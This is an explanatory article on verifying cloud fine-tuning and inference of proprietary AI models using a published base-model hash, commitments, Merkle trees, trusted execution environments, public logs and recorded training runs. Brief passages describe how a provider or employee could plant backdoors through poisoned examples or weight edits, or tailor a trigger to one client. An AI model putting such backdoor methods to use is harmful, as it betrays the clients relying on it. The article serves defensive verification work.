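# Auditing cloud fine-tuning and inference of proprietary models with a published hash of the base model

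## What the customer of a hosted fine-tuning service cannot see

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to one customer's task or style. The developer of a proprietary base model keeps its weights secret. These are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. The client is a customer who wants a tuned version and sends data to a cloud service. The provider is the company that runs the service, whether or not it developed the base model. It does the training, keeps the resulting weights and uses them to answer requests. An outside auditor is anyone else who checks the provider's claims, such as a regulator or a hired examiner.

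The client of a hosted fine-tuning service pays for work it cannot see. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026), Jin and colleagues proposed AFTUNE, a system for checking that work. It depends on the provider publishing a cryptographic hash of the base model, a short fingerprint of its weights, before entering any fine-tuning contract. The client can then trace the training run, and later the model's answers, back to that hash.

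### One job, from upload to answer

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical job. The customer uploads a file with one example conversation per line and gets back a file identifier. The customer then names a base model (gpt-4.1-nano in the example), specifies the file and starts the job. Minutes or hours later, the service returns a record that shows the job succeeded and lists ten epochs (complete passes over the data), a batch size of 1, 1,700 trained tokens, a random seed, and a name for the new model that begins with "ft:". The customer uses this name in each request to get answers from the new model.

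The client has no direct knowledge of what happens after the upload. Everything in the record is the provider's account of its own work. The record identifies the base model by a string, but nothing connects that string to a particular file of weights. For a job with ten passes over the data, a client could count the tokens in the training file, multiply by ten and find that the total agrees with the record. The bill would be consistent even if the ten passes had never happened. OpenAI also keeps the model's state after each of the last three epochs, with figures for loss and accuracy. The client can send prompts to these checkpoints, but only through the same interface and with the same trust in the provider.

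Other hosts show and withhold much the same information. In Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for its tuning jobs, the job record includes the number of training steps and the number of examples that the service dropped, with reasons for a partial sample of them. Clients can choose a storage folder for the output files, the batch size and an absolute learning rate only when the model is open source. For Google's own models, the client sets the learning rate as a multiple of Google's default, so it may not know all the settings it has agreed to. With Veo, Google's video model, 10% of the training mixture comes by default from an internal Google dataset that the client cannot see. Google documents this and lets the client change the ratio, so it is not a breach of contract, but a client who wanted to verify such a run would need some assurance about the data it has never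 seen.

Amazon's Bedrock service lets clients encrypt a tuned model with a key they control and log each request the service makes for that key. This gives the client some control over access but does not show which weights were encrypted. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes the tuned models as "managed and stored by AWS". Bedrock also keeps none of the training data after the job finishes, so anyone checking the run later needs the client's own copy.

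Renting someone else's processors does not require this secrecy. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets clients write the training loop themselves and download the trained weights, but it works with open-weight models such as Qwen and Llama, whose weights are already public.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's schedule of retired products, existing customers cannot create new fine-tuning jobs starting January 6, 2027, and OpenAI will serve their existing tuned models until it retires the base models. Tuned versions of gpt-4.1-nano shut down on October 23, 2026. After a shutdown, the customer cannot send test prompts, so any evidence about the run must come from records.

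### How a provider can depart from the contract

Jin and colleagues list ways a provider could exploit the client's position. The simplest is to train less than agreed. In their example, a client pays for 3 epochs over 100,000 samples but receives a model trained for 1 epoch over 50,000, which is 50,000 sample passes instead of 300,000, or a sixth of the work. The model may still pass rough checks, and its weakness would show mainly on held-out data and unusual inputs. A provider can make a similar saving by cutting batches short or departing from the agreed schedule of settings.

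A provider can also start from a cheaper model than the one in the contract, or switch to one partway through the run. It can also alter the data or the weights, though the motive is then more likely to be sabotage than saving money. Jin and colleagues imagine a malicious employee who plants a backdoor by adding examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, then deletes the examples after training. Someone with access to the weights can plant a backdoor by editing them directly, without any poisoned data.

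After training, the provider may depart from the agreed service in two more ways. It may serve a different model under the tuned model's name, such as the untuned base model or a distilled copy (a small model trained to imitate the large one). It may also return cached or templated text instead of computing an answer to the request, or tamper with genuine answers to steer what the client does next.

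It is hard to say how common any of this is in fine-tuning, because clients cannot see the misconduct. The closest evidence concerns ordinary access to models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to pass requests on to official models such as GPT-5, and found evidence consistent with false claims about the model at some of their endpoints. These resellers are much less reputable than the large cloud hosts, so the finding should not be extended to those hosts. Providers can also substitute a model unintentionally, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts as part of the same problem.

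### Why testing the finished model does not settle it

OpenAI advises clients to hold back some examples and test the tuned model on them. Clients should do this, but the test measures only how well the model performs on those examples. A model that received a sixth of the training may score nearly as well as one that received all of it, and a backdoor doesn't change the score unless the test inputs contain its trigger.

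Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that even an auditor who has the weights generally cannot tell which inputs produced them, because the same code and data can yield different weights on a second run. A mismatch on a rerun is therefore weak evidence that the inputs differed. Aguirre and Millet also note that a provider could deploy a different model from the one an auditor correctly certified.

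Researchers have built statistical tests for that last problem. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* formalizes it as judging from sampled answers whether the provider's actual distribution $P_{actual}(y|x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ matches the advertised model's distribution $P_{spec}(y|x)$. This is difficult because honest providers run the same model in different configurations, and dishonest ones can substitute another model only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method on 26 honest endpoints and six substitute models, using 143,955 responses in all. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest endpoint. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the method detected this with a probability of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and presumably with a lower probability in the other three.

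*AgentProv* (2026) reports that tests on text can also wrongly flag honest providers of agentic services, where the model acts by calling software tools. Its alternative compares which tools the model calls in prepared situations, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model checkpoints it evaluated.

That is a strong result, but the method needs a trusted reference copy to compare against. A privately tuned proprietary model has none, because the only copy is held by the provider under suspicion. Even a perfect identity test would not show how the model was trained. If the provider trained for only one epoch and served the resulting model, the test would pass.

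### Five tools for checking hidden work

A hash function turns data of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a model file of many gigabytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold the same file by comparing 32 bytes. However, comparing hashes doesn't show whether two different results are close. If two processors round a neural network calculation differently in the last digit, the hashes of their results are unrelated, so checks that repeat a calculation on other hardware also compare the numbers themselves, within a tolerance.

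A commitment is a published value that ties its author to some data without disclosing them. It has to be binding, so that the author cannot later produce different data that fit the same value, and hiding, so that the value reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash binds well but hides only what people cannot guess. Nobody will guess the weights of an unreleased model, but a setting such as the number of epochs has so few plausible values that a reader could hash them all and look for the match. The usual remedy is to mix in a random number $r$ and publish $C = H(r \| m)$, where $m$ is the data, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ denotes concatenation. To open the commitment, the author reveals $r$ and $m$.

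A Merkle tree lets someone check one piece of a large file without having the rest. The owner cuts the file into pieces and hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, the root. Anyone who knows the root can verify any piece using the neighbouring hashes along the path from that piece to the root. For a file of 1,048,576 pieces, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. An auditor could check one layer of a model against a published root this way without receiving the other layers.

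A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change its code and memory. Remote attestation lets a client elsewhere check which software the TEE has loaded. The hardware hashes the software and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and the client compares the hash with the one it expects. If the client trusts the chip, it has reason to believe the verdict of a checking program that runs on secret weights inside the TEE. Memory is a practical constraint. Jin and colleagues used Intel's versions, SGX and TDX, with 16 gigabytes of protected memory, the most their machine supported, whereas a model with 14 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 28 gigabytes.

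A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. It convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the statement is that a tuned model was produced by running a stated training program on a particular starting model and a committed dataset. The verifier sees the hash of the starting model, the description of the program and the commitment to the data, but not the data. The obstacle is the amount of computation the prover must do. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) observed that practical proofs of training then existed only for simple tasks such as linear and logistic regression. The 2025 design gets closer to language models mainly by targeting methods such as LoRA, which freezes the base weights and trains small added matrices.

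### The chain from base model to answer

An honest provider trains the base weights $\theta_0$ on data $D$ with settings $\Pi$ to get the final weights $\theta_T = \text{Train}(\theta_0, D, \Pi)$, and answers a request $x$ with $y = \text{Infer}(\theta_T, x)$. The client knows $D$, $x$, $y$ and as much of $\Pi$ as the provider discloses. An audit has to establish five links to get from this knowledge to confidence in $y$.

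| Link | What the audit must establish | What slips through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Published base model | The run began from the weights whose hash the provider published | A cheaper starting model |
| Agreed data and settings | The run used the client's examples and the contracted settings | Poisoned or missing examples, altered settings |
| Recorded run | Each recorded training state follows from the one before | Skipped steps, a switch of model partway |
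| Final weights | The stored model is the one that the last step produced | Edits to the weights after training |
| Served answer | The stored model produced this answer to this request | Another model, cached or invented answers |

On its own, the published hash doesn't prevent a provider from publishing the hash of its best model and running every client's job on its worst. The hash becomes useful once the provider must also commit to the states of the run as it goes, because the first of those states then has to match the published value. In AFTUNE, the client later picks parts of the run and has a TEE recompute them. The audit relies on two fixed values, the hash of the base weights that the provider publishes and the hash of the training data that the client computes itself.

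Jin and colleagues insist that the provider publish the hash before signing any contract, because it then has no particular client to target and cannot prepare a base model with a weakness made for that client. A provider that wanted to harm all its clients could still publish the hash of a bad model.

In their design, the client does the checking. Other schemes let someone else do it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* has a trusted third party, perhaps a non-profit or a rival provider, repeat the training when a client suspects foul play. In *OVIG* (2026), the checking falls to an audit committee with an odd number of members, and the provider must commit to its results before anyone reveals which parts the committee will examine. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the verifier can be an auditor, a platform or a customer.

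These arrangements do not carry over directly to a proprietary base model. In *OVIG*, the party that orders the training owns the model and specifies the starting checkpoint in a public task, whereas here the provider keeps the starting weights secret from everyone. Opening AFTUNE's audit to outsiders would therefore go beyond what Jin and colleagues describe. The client holds the training data and can hash them, but a regulator starts with neither the data nor the weights, so it needs the cooperation of both the client and the provider.

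## Publishing a hash of the base model

Before a provider can publish a hash of its base model, it has to decide exactly which bytes to include. The weights are the obvious part, but the same weights behave differently with a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the numbered pieces a model reads, or with an edited configuration file, which contains settings such as the number of layers. The hash also depends on the number format. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes in bfloat16, a two-byte format, and 32 gigabytes in the four-byte float32. Converting from bfloat16 to float32 leaves every value the same but gives the file an unrelated hash.

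The provider also has to specify the order in which to hash the bytes. A model file stores its weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Two files with identical tensors can have different hashes if the tensors are in a different order or the headers differ. The provider can avoid these false mismatches by sorting the tensors by name and hashing each one's name, shape, number format and values. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models, instead packs the files into a standard disk image, so that anyone who repeats the packing gets the same hash.

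Software for signing the result already exists. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher lists every file with its hash and signs the whole list with one digital signature. The files can include weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. Anyone with the publisher's public key can confirm who signed the list, so a provider cannot plausibly disown it later. NVIDIA uses the format in its public model catalogue.

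People who download models can hash the files and compare the hashes with the signed list. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend doing this before any testing, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, because tests can show how a model behaves but not which model it is. The client of a proprietary service has no files to hash, so it can only save the published hash and wait for a later check inside a TEE. When the hash is published, nobody outside the provider can tell whether its 32 bytes come from the advertised model or from random data.

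Hashing the base model takes little computation because the provider does it only once per model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes.

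### Hashing in chunks

SHA-256 processes a file in order, mixing each piece into the result so far, so a graphics processor (GPU) cannot speed it up by working on many pieces at once. A wait of a few minutes hardly matters for a hash published once, but it matters in AFTUNE because the provider hashes weights and other values repeatedly during the run, and the GPU stops training until each hash is ready. Jin and colleagues therefore cut every tensor into chunks and hash the chunks in parallel. If the provider uses the same method for its published hash, a client can compare it directly with the hashes from the run.

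For a tensor $X$ with $n_X$ numbers and a chunk size of $C$ numbers, the procedure is:

$$m = \lceil n_X / C \rceil, \qquad h_k = H(\text{chunk}_k) \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, m-1$$

$$\text{Hash}(X) = H(h_0 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_{m-1})$$

Here $H$ is an ordinary hash function, by default BLAKE3. The GPU computes all the $h_k$ at the same time, and the main processor then joins them in order and hashes the result.

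In an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter, a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, or about 33.6 megabytes. Jin and colleagues used $C = 3{,}072$ for Llama-3.1-8B, which splits such a matrix into 5,462 chunks. Each chunk is 6,144 bytes except the last, which holds only 1,024 numbers. The chunk hashes total 174,784 bytes, which the main processor reduces to one 32-byte value. The whole model has about 2.6 million chunks, so its 16 gigabytes of weights become about 83 megabytes of chunk hashes and finally one 32-byte value per tensor.

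The hash depends on the chunk size $C$, so the provider has to publish $C$ along with the hash function and the number format. Jin and colleagues used chunks of 4,096 for another model, Qwen3-14B, and hashing the Llama matrix with that chunk size would give an unrelated value. The hash also doesn't depend on a tensor's shape. A 2-by-6 matrix has the same hash as a 3-by-4 matrix if both contain the same twelve numbers in the same order, so the signed configuration has to specify the shapes.

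### One hash, a list of hashes or a tree

A provider can publish one hash of the whole model, a separate hash for each tensor, or the root of a Merkle tree built over the tensor hashes. The table compares these options for a 16-gigabyte model with 300 tensors.

| Form | Size | What an auditor does to check one tensor | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of the whole model | 32 bytes | Hash all 16 gigabytes | Whether a complete copy they hold is identical |
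| One hash per tensor | 9,600 bytes | Hash that tensor and look it up | Which tensors changed between versions, and whether any single tensor they hold is identical |
| Merkle root | 32 bytes | Hash that tensor and combine it with up to 9 other hashes | Whether a complete copy they hold is identical |

The list of tensor hashes is the most convenient option for an auditor, but it also reveals the most about the model. If version 1.1 of a model differs from version 1.0 only in its last eight layers, a competitor with both lists can see that. Auditors want the same information when a fine-tuning job modifies some layers and freezes the rest. Gan and Ghodsi offer per-layer hashes in Sentry, their system for authenticating models on GPUs, partly for such jobs.

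Anyone who holds candidate weights can also test them against the list of tensor hashes. A rival who suspects that a proprietary model began as a well-known open-weight one can hash the open model's tensors and look for those hashes in the provider's list. A match on even one tensor, which the provider never retrained, would confirm the suspicion. If the provider publishes only one hash of the whole model, this test works only when the two models are bit-for-bit identical. A buyer of stolen weights could still use that hash to confirm that the copy is genuine.

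A Merkle root reveals no more than a single hash until the provider lets an auditor check a piece of the model. The auditor then sees the hash of a neighbouring tensor and a few hashes from higher in the tree. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) describes Merkle trees as lacking privacy guarantees. This matters most for small files. An outsider could guess the contents of a configuration file, check the guesses against its hash, and learn the dimensions of an unreleased model. The provider can hide each leaf's contents by mixing in a random number $r_i$, but it then has to keep every $r_i$ until the last possible audit and supply it to the TEE.

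Each node of the tree should also have few children. Baser and colleagues show that if each node has $B$ children, a proof for one of $n$ leaves takes on the order of $(B-1)\log_B n$ hashes. For 16,777,216 leaves, that is 24 hashes with two children per node and 252 with 64.

Gan and Ghodsi also implement lattice hashing, which adds the hashes of the pieces as vectors. If the provider changes one layer, it subtracts the old layer's hash from the total and adds the new one. This suits frequent updates but not piecewise audits, because a provider could always submit a false layer and invent a total for the remaining layers that makes the sum match the published hash.

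AFTUNE's clients see more than the public does, whichever form of the hash the provider publishes. At the start of a run, the provider sends each client the hashes of every layer's parameters, with no random number mixed in. By comparing these hashes, a client that ran jobs on two versions of a base model could work out which layers had changed. To keep this secret, a provider would have to change AFTUNE's records as well as the hash it publishes.

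### Why the hash has to come before the contract

Jin and colleagues recommend publishing the hash early because the provider has no client to target yet. This reasoning holds for anything the provider learns from the contract or afterwards. For example, the provider cannot have built the base model around the client's training examples, or chosen a backdoor trigger from them, before receiving them.

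The argument is weaker when the provider can predict who the client will be, for example because a ministry has announced a tender or a bank is about to renew an agreement. The provider could plant a backdoor that responds to the ministry's name before publishing the hash. The model would behave normally for everyone else. The backdoor would have to survive the ministry's own fine-tuning, which makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

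The client's protection therefore comes from the time between the hash's publication and the moment when the provider could first have expected the client's business, which may be long before they sign a contract. The client can lengthen this time by choosing a base model whose hash was public before the client announced its plans or approached the provider. The drawback is that the model will be older, and providers retire older models.

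The provider can also get around the argument by publishing hashes of many versions. Suppose it publishes hashes of 1,024 slightly different models, some with backdoors suited to particular kinds of client. Even though every hash predates the contract, the provider can still pick a model after it has met the client. Choosing among 1,024 models gives it $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of tailoring, as much as ten yes-or-no decisions about the client. Storing that many models takes space, but if they differ in only one layer, the provider can keep a single copy of the other layers.

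A contract can take the choice of version away from the provider by letting the client pick, or by naming a fixed rule such as the newest version published before a certain date. A stricter rule would allow only one base version at a time for all clients, so that any weights used to attack one client would also be used for the others. Publishing tensor hashes would help because outsiders could see that a thousand supposed versions differed in a single layer and ask why. However, the provider has an interest in hiding its changes, which conflicts with the clients' interest in noticing suspicious ones.

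### Showing everyone the same hash

The timing argument also fails if the provider can show different hashes to different people. A provider that puts the hash on its own website controls what each visitor sees. After meeting a client, it could prepare a model for that client and then show them a page with a new hash and an old date. Signatures help a little, because two clients with different signed hashes for the same model version can prove that the provider issued both, but only if they compare the hashes.

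A public append-only log makes such comparisons much easier. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove one without giving readers a way to detect it. The entries are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the operator signs each new root. Write $e_5$ for the hash of the fifth entry, and so on. If the root after four entries is $R_4$, then the root after seven is:

$$R_7 = H\big(R_4 \,\|\, H(H(e_5 \,\|\, e_6) \,\|\, e_7)\big)$$

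Someone who saved $R_4$ needs only one more value, the combined hash of the three new entries, to confirm that the first four are still there and unaltered. If the operator had rewritten any of them, hashing $R_4$ with that value would not produce the new root.

The log also gives the client a more reliable date than the provider's signature does, since a provider can set its own clock back. Before first contacting the provider, the client saves the log's current root. Later it asks for a proof that the entry for the base model lies under that saved root. A valid proof shows that the hash was in the log before the client made contact.

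Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a log of this kind. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains that the project's tool can record each signing of a model in the log, and that people who verify the model check a proof that the log includes the signing. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for entries they did not make, which could mean that someone else is using their identity. Clients of a fine-tuning service would instead need to watch for a second hash that the provider itself issued for a version it had already published. The log does not stop the provider from adding a second hash, but everyone can see the new entry.

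A valid signature does not guarantee that the hash is in a public log. The OMS format also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, and Sigstore's tool works with private installations, including private logs. The contract therefore has to specify which log is acceptable.

The log's operator could cheat too, by keeping two versions of the log and showing them to different audiences. Each version would pass the checks described above. Clients or independent witnesses can detect this by comparing the signed roots they received for the same number of entries, since two different roots prove that the operator split the log. One comparison covers every entry by every provider, so it takes far less coordination than comparing each model's hash separately.

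### Matching the first training state to the published hash

In AFTUNE, the provider sends the client hashes of the parameters at step 0. When the client later asks for a check, a TEE on the provider's side loads and hashes the weights of a few layers. The check fails if any of these hashes is not among the recorded hashes. The client learns whether the check passed but never receives the weights. Loading weights involves no arithmetic, so the comparison needs no tolerance.

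The client still has to connect the layer hashes to the published value. Jin and colleagues define that value as a single hash of all the starting parameters, $h_0 = H(\theta_0)$, and do not specify how to derive it from the separate layer hashes that the TEE checks. The solution depends on what the provider published:

- If it published a list of hashes for the same units that the run records, the client compares the two lists.
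- If it published a Merkle root over those hashes, the client already has all the leaves from step 0 and can recompute the root on a laptop. For 300 tensors this means processing 9,600 bytes.
- If it published one hash of a single large file, a TEE has to read the whole file once, compute the file's hash and the separate hashes in the same pass, and sign a statement that lists both. It can discard each tensor after hashing it, so a 28-gigabyte model can pass through 16 gigabytes of protected memory. Later clients can reuse the statement.

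Comparing hashes is not enough by itself, because a provider could copy its published hashes into the record and train a different model. The TEE's check shows that the provider has weights with those hashes, and repeating the run's first calculations with those weights shows whether the run used them.

Honest providers can fail the match if their training software rearranges the weights, for example by merging three matrices into one or splitting a tensor across several GPUs. The TEE has to undo such changes before hashing. If the provider published bfloat16 weights and trained in float32, the TEE can convert the weights back to bfloat16 and recover the original bytes. If the provider published float32 weights and trained in bfloat16, rounding has destroyed information, so the TEE has to load the published weights, hash them and do the rounding itself.

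The base model's hash also doesn't cover all of the starting state. AdamW, a common training algorithm, keeps running averages computed from past gradients, and these normally start at zero. A provider that started them at other values could push the weights in a direction of its choosing during the first steps, and the hash of the starting weights would still match. The checking program can rule this out by confirming that the averages are zero at step 0. LoRA's added matrices need a separate check because they aren't part of the base model either. Normally one matrix in each pair starts at zero, so that the pair has no effect at first, and the other starts with random values, which the contract can require to be generated from a specified seed. The base weights are easier to check with LoRA than with full fine-tuning because they stay frozen, so an auditor can compare them with the published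 hash at any step.

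## Fixing the training data and recording the run

Matching the starting weights to the published hash shows which model the run started from, but the final weights also depend on how the provider trained it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, describes the final weights as the nearly deterministic result of the settings, including the random seed, and the sequence of training data. If the client and the provider fix all of these before training starts, there is essentially one correct run, and an auditor can compare the provider's records with it.

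### What to agree before training

The contract needs to list the training settings precisely enough for someone else to repeat the run. The list should give the number of epochs, the batch size, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate at every step, the number format and the length at which the provider cuts off examples. With 100,000 examples, 3 epochs and a batch size of 16, the run must have 18,750 steps, so a record with only 12,000 is incomplete. Both sides sign a hash of the list. If the provider considers a setting secret, such as the absolute learning rate behind Google's multiplier, it can commit to the value with a random number mixed in and open the commitment only inside a TEE.

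For each run in its experiments, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* publishes the Merkle root of the dataset, the hash of the starting weights, the hash of the settings and the seed that determines which examples the run draws at each step. A contract could require the same four values.

The order of the examples belongs on the list too, because a model trained on the same examples in a different order ends up with different weights. Conventional data loaders change the batches when the number of GPUs changes (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026). *OPEN-1B*, the paper that points this out, describes training a 1.6-billion-parameter model so that anyone can repeat any step. To keep the batches the same, its training software first computes a single order from the seed and the list of data files, then divides the work among the GPUs. With $R$ GPUs, GPU number $r$ takes sequence $m$ if $m \bmod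 R = r$. Sequence 13 goes to GPU 1 in a group of four and to GPU 5 in a group of eight, but it belongs to the same training step either way.

The seed controls the shuffling of the data, the starting values of LoRA's added matrices and any random choices during training. A provider that picks the seed after seeing the data could try many orders and keep the one it prefers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way for the trainer to commit to the seed in advance and for a verifier to check that commitment. The provider and client could also generate the seed together. The provider commits to a random number, the client replies with its own, and the hash of both becomes the seed, so neither side can control it.

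Donaghy and colleagues explain that the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. They therefore use a generator that computes the random number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$. With such a generator, a TEE that repeats only steps 400 to 407 of a run could also produce the random numbers for those steps without generating the earlier ones.

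Finally, the list should name the GPU model and the software versions. *Hawkeye* (2026), which studies how to reproduce GPU arithmetic on a CPU, gives a calculation that returns 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. An honest provider that moved a job from one GPU model to the other would get slightly different weights.

### Who hashes the data

In AFTUNE, the client hashes its own data, both the inputs and the labels (the answers the model should learn to give), so it doesn't have to trust the provider to do this. If a malicious employee adds poisoned examples and deletes them afterwards, an audit will detect the change if it covers a step with altered inputs, because the hash of that step's inputs will differ from the client's.

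However, hashing the uploaded file is not enough, because the provider's software processes it before training. The software adds markers between conversation turns, converts the text into tokens, pads short examples and groups the examples into batches. The client has to repeat these steps to get matching hashes, so it needs the tokenizer and the exact formatting rules. If the provider keeps these secret, a TEE has to convert the client's file instead. The client also needs a complete list of the examples the service dropped. If the service silently drops the fifth example, every later example may move up one place, and nearly all the batch hashes will then differ from the client's even though the provider did nothing dishonest.

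The provider may add examples from its own collection to the client's training data, as Google does by default with Veo. The client cannot hash these examples, so the provider should commit to them before training, and the contract should specify how the run mixes them with the client's. An audit can then confirm that the provider didn't change its examples later, though the client still won't know what they contain.

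An outside auditor may need to see some of the client's data, for example to check that a medical model was not trained on identifiable patient records. The client can build a Merkle tree and give the auditor the root. Each leaf contains one example and a random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the example from its hash. The client can then show the auditor individual examples without handing over the rest. The auditor, not the client, should choose which examples to see. If 1% of the examples break a rule, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

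The auditor must also confirm that the run used the dataset committed to by the Merkle root. AFTUNE hashes the inputs of each step together, so with a batch size of 16, an auditor who wants to trace one example to its step would normally need the other fifteen. A TEE can remove that need by reading the whole batch, checking it against both the Merkle root and the recorded hash, and reporting only whether they match.

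*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that can check whether a run used one particular document, which random selection does poorly. The system stores two hashes of every batch during training. One is an ordinary secure hash that ties the batch to the record. The other is a fast rolling hash, computed by sliding a window along the text, which lets a verifier look for fragments of the data. The system made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much GPU memory. It was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and the main performance runs used two GPUs. However, the verifier needs the starting weights, and the guarantees do not extend to models available only through an API, so a provider of proprietary models would have to run the verifier's part inside a TEE.

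### Dividing the run into blocks

Once the inputs are fixed, the provider has to record the training run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes a training transcript as the settings, the data sequence and complete copies of the weights saved every $k$ steps ($W_0, W_k, W_{2k}, \dots$). A verifier picks two neighbouring copies and repeats the steps between them. Repeating them requires enough memory for the whole model, which is a problem for a TEE with 16 gigabytes, so AFTUNE divides the run by layer as well as by time.

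Each training step has three stages. In the forward pass, each layer receives numbers called activations from the previous layer and calculates new ones for the next. In the backward pass, gradients travel in the opposite direction, measuring how a small change in each number would affect the model's error. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters. A group of neighbouring layers interacts with the rest of the model only through the activations and gradients at its two edges. An auditor who has those values and the group's starting parameters can recalculate everything inside the group.

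Jin and colleagues divide the $L$ layers into groups of $B_L$ and the $T$ steps into groups of $B_S$. A block is one group of layers over one group of steps, so the run has $\lceil L/B_L \rceil \times \lceil T/B_S \rceil$ blocks. With 40 layers, 128 steps, $B_L = 4$ and $B_S = 8$, there are 10 × 16 = 160 blocks. For each of them, the provider records:

- the activations entering and leaving the group of layers at every step;
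- the gradients at the same two edges at every step;
- the parameters and optimizer values of those layers before the first step and after the last.

The activations that leave layers 1 to 4 also enter layers 5 to 8, so the provider stores and hashes them once. With ten groups of layers, it stores 11 sets of activations per step instead of 20. Neighbouring groups share gradients in the same way, and each block's final parameters are the starting parameters of the next block in time. Sharing saves space and prevents the provider from giving neighbouring blocks conflicting values. If it records a false output for layers 1 to 4, that block is wrong, and layers 5 to 8 must take the same false values as input.

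The provider keeps the values and sends the client only their hashes, which it computes in chunks on the GPU. It must send the hashes for all the layers in a group of steps at the same time. Activations depend on earlier layers and gradients on later ones, so a provider that could commit to some layers first would have more freedom to adjust the others.

### Saving fewer copies of the weights

Storing the full parameters after every group of steps would take a lot of space. AFTUNE lets the provider save a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and optimizer values, once every $I_C$ groups, though the provider still hashes the parameters after each group. With groups of $B_S = 8$ steps and $I_C = 8$, the provider hashes the parameters every 8 steps and saves a checkpoint every 64. If the client wants to check steps 56 to 63, counting from zero, the provider starts from the checkpoint at step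 0 and repeats 56 steps to recover the missing parameters. For Qwen3-14B, Jin and colleagues measured a worst-case preparation time of 28.0 seconds with these settings.

The total storage is

$$\frac{\lceil T/B_S \rceil}{I_C}\,(|\theta| + |s|) \;+\; \big(\lceil L/B_L \rceil + 1\big)\, T\, (|x| + |\nabla x|)$$

where $|\theta|$ and $|s|$ are the sizes of the parameters and optimizer values, and $|x|$ and $|\nabla x|$ are the sizes of one set of activations and one set of gradients. The first term covers the checkpoints, and the second covers everything at the edges between layers. Increasing $I_C$ shrinks only the first term.

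Saving fewer checkpoints also means that the provider has to recompute the missing parameters exactly, down to the last bit, because the TEE compares them with the recorded hash. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism, which means identical results each time on the same machine and software, from reproducibility, which means identical results on different hardware as well. AFTUNE needs only determinism here, because the provider can repeat the steps on the same kind of GPU. However, the provider has to keep that GPU model and software available until the client's last opportunity to audit, which could be years after the run.

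Determinism can also slow training down. *DASH* (2026), which proposes a faster way of scheduling deterministic attention calculations, reports that deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. Jin and colleagues divide AFTUNE's extra training time into hashing, reading and writing data, and other recording work, but they don't list determinism separately. A provider that normally trains without it could therefore see a larger slowdown than they report. Some operations have no deterministic version. In DINOv2-Giant, an image model, Jin and colleagues put the layers with such operations into their own blocks and saved those layers' parameters at every boundary.

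### The cost of recording

Jin and colleagues measured the overhead of recording 128 training steps at a batch size of 16, or 2,048 examples in total. They trained the full models in bfloat16 with the simple optimizer SGD on NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The data were conversations about mental health.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Training time | Extra time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | No recording | 114.9 s | – | – |
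| | 2 × 4 | 146.6 s | 28% | 303.8 GB |
| | 4 × 8 | 134.9 s | 17% | 206.4 GB |
| | 4 × 16 | 128.1 s | 11% | 178.9 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No recording | 62.8 s | – | – |
| | 2 × 4 | 85.7 s | 36% | 201.0 GB |
| | 4 × 8 | 76.1 s | 21% | 146.2 GB |
| | 4 × 16 | 74.0 s | 18% | 131.3 GB |

Larger blocks need less recording because they have fewer edges, but they take longer to check. Most of the extra time usually goes to hashing. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also treated each complete step as one unit. On Qwen3-14B, this added 64% to the training time and used 552.9 gigabytes. The relative overhead was higher for the two image models, at 25% to 83% for DINOv2-Giant and 26% to 71% for the smaller ViT-Large.

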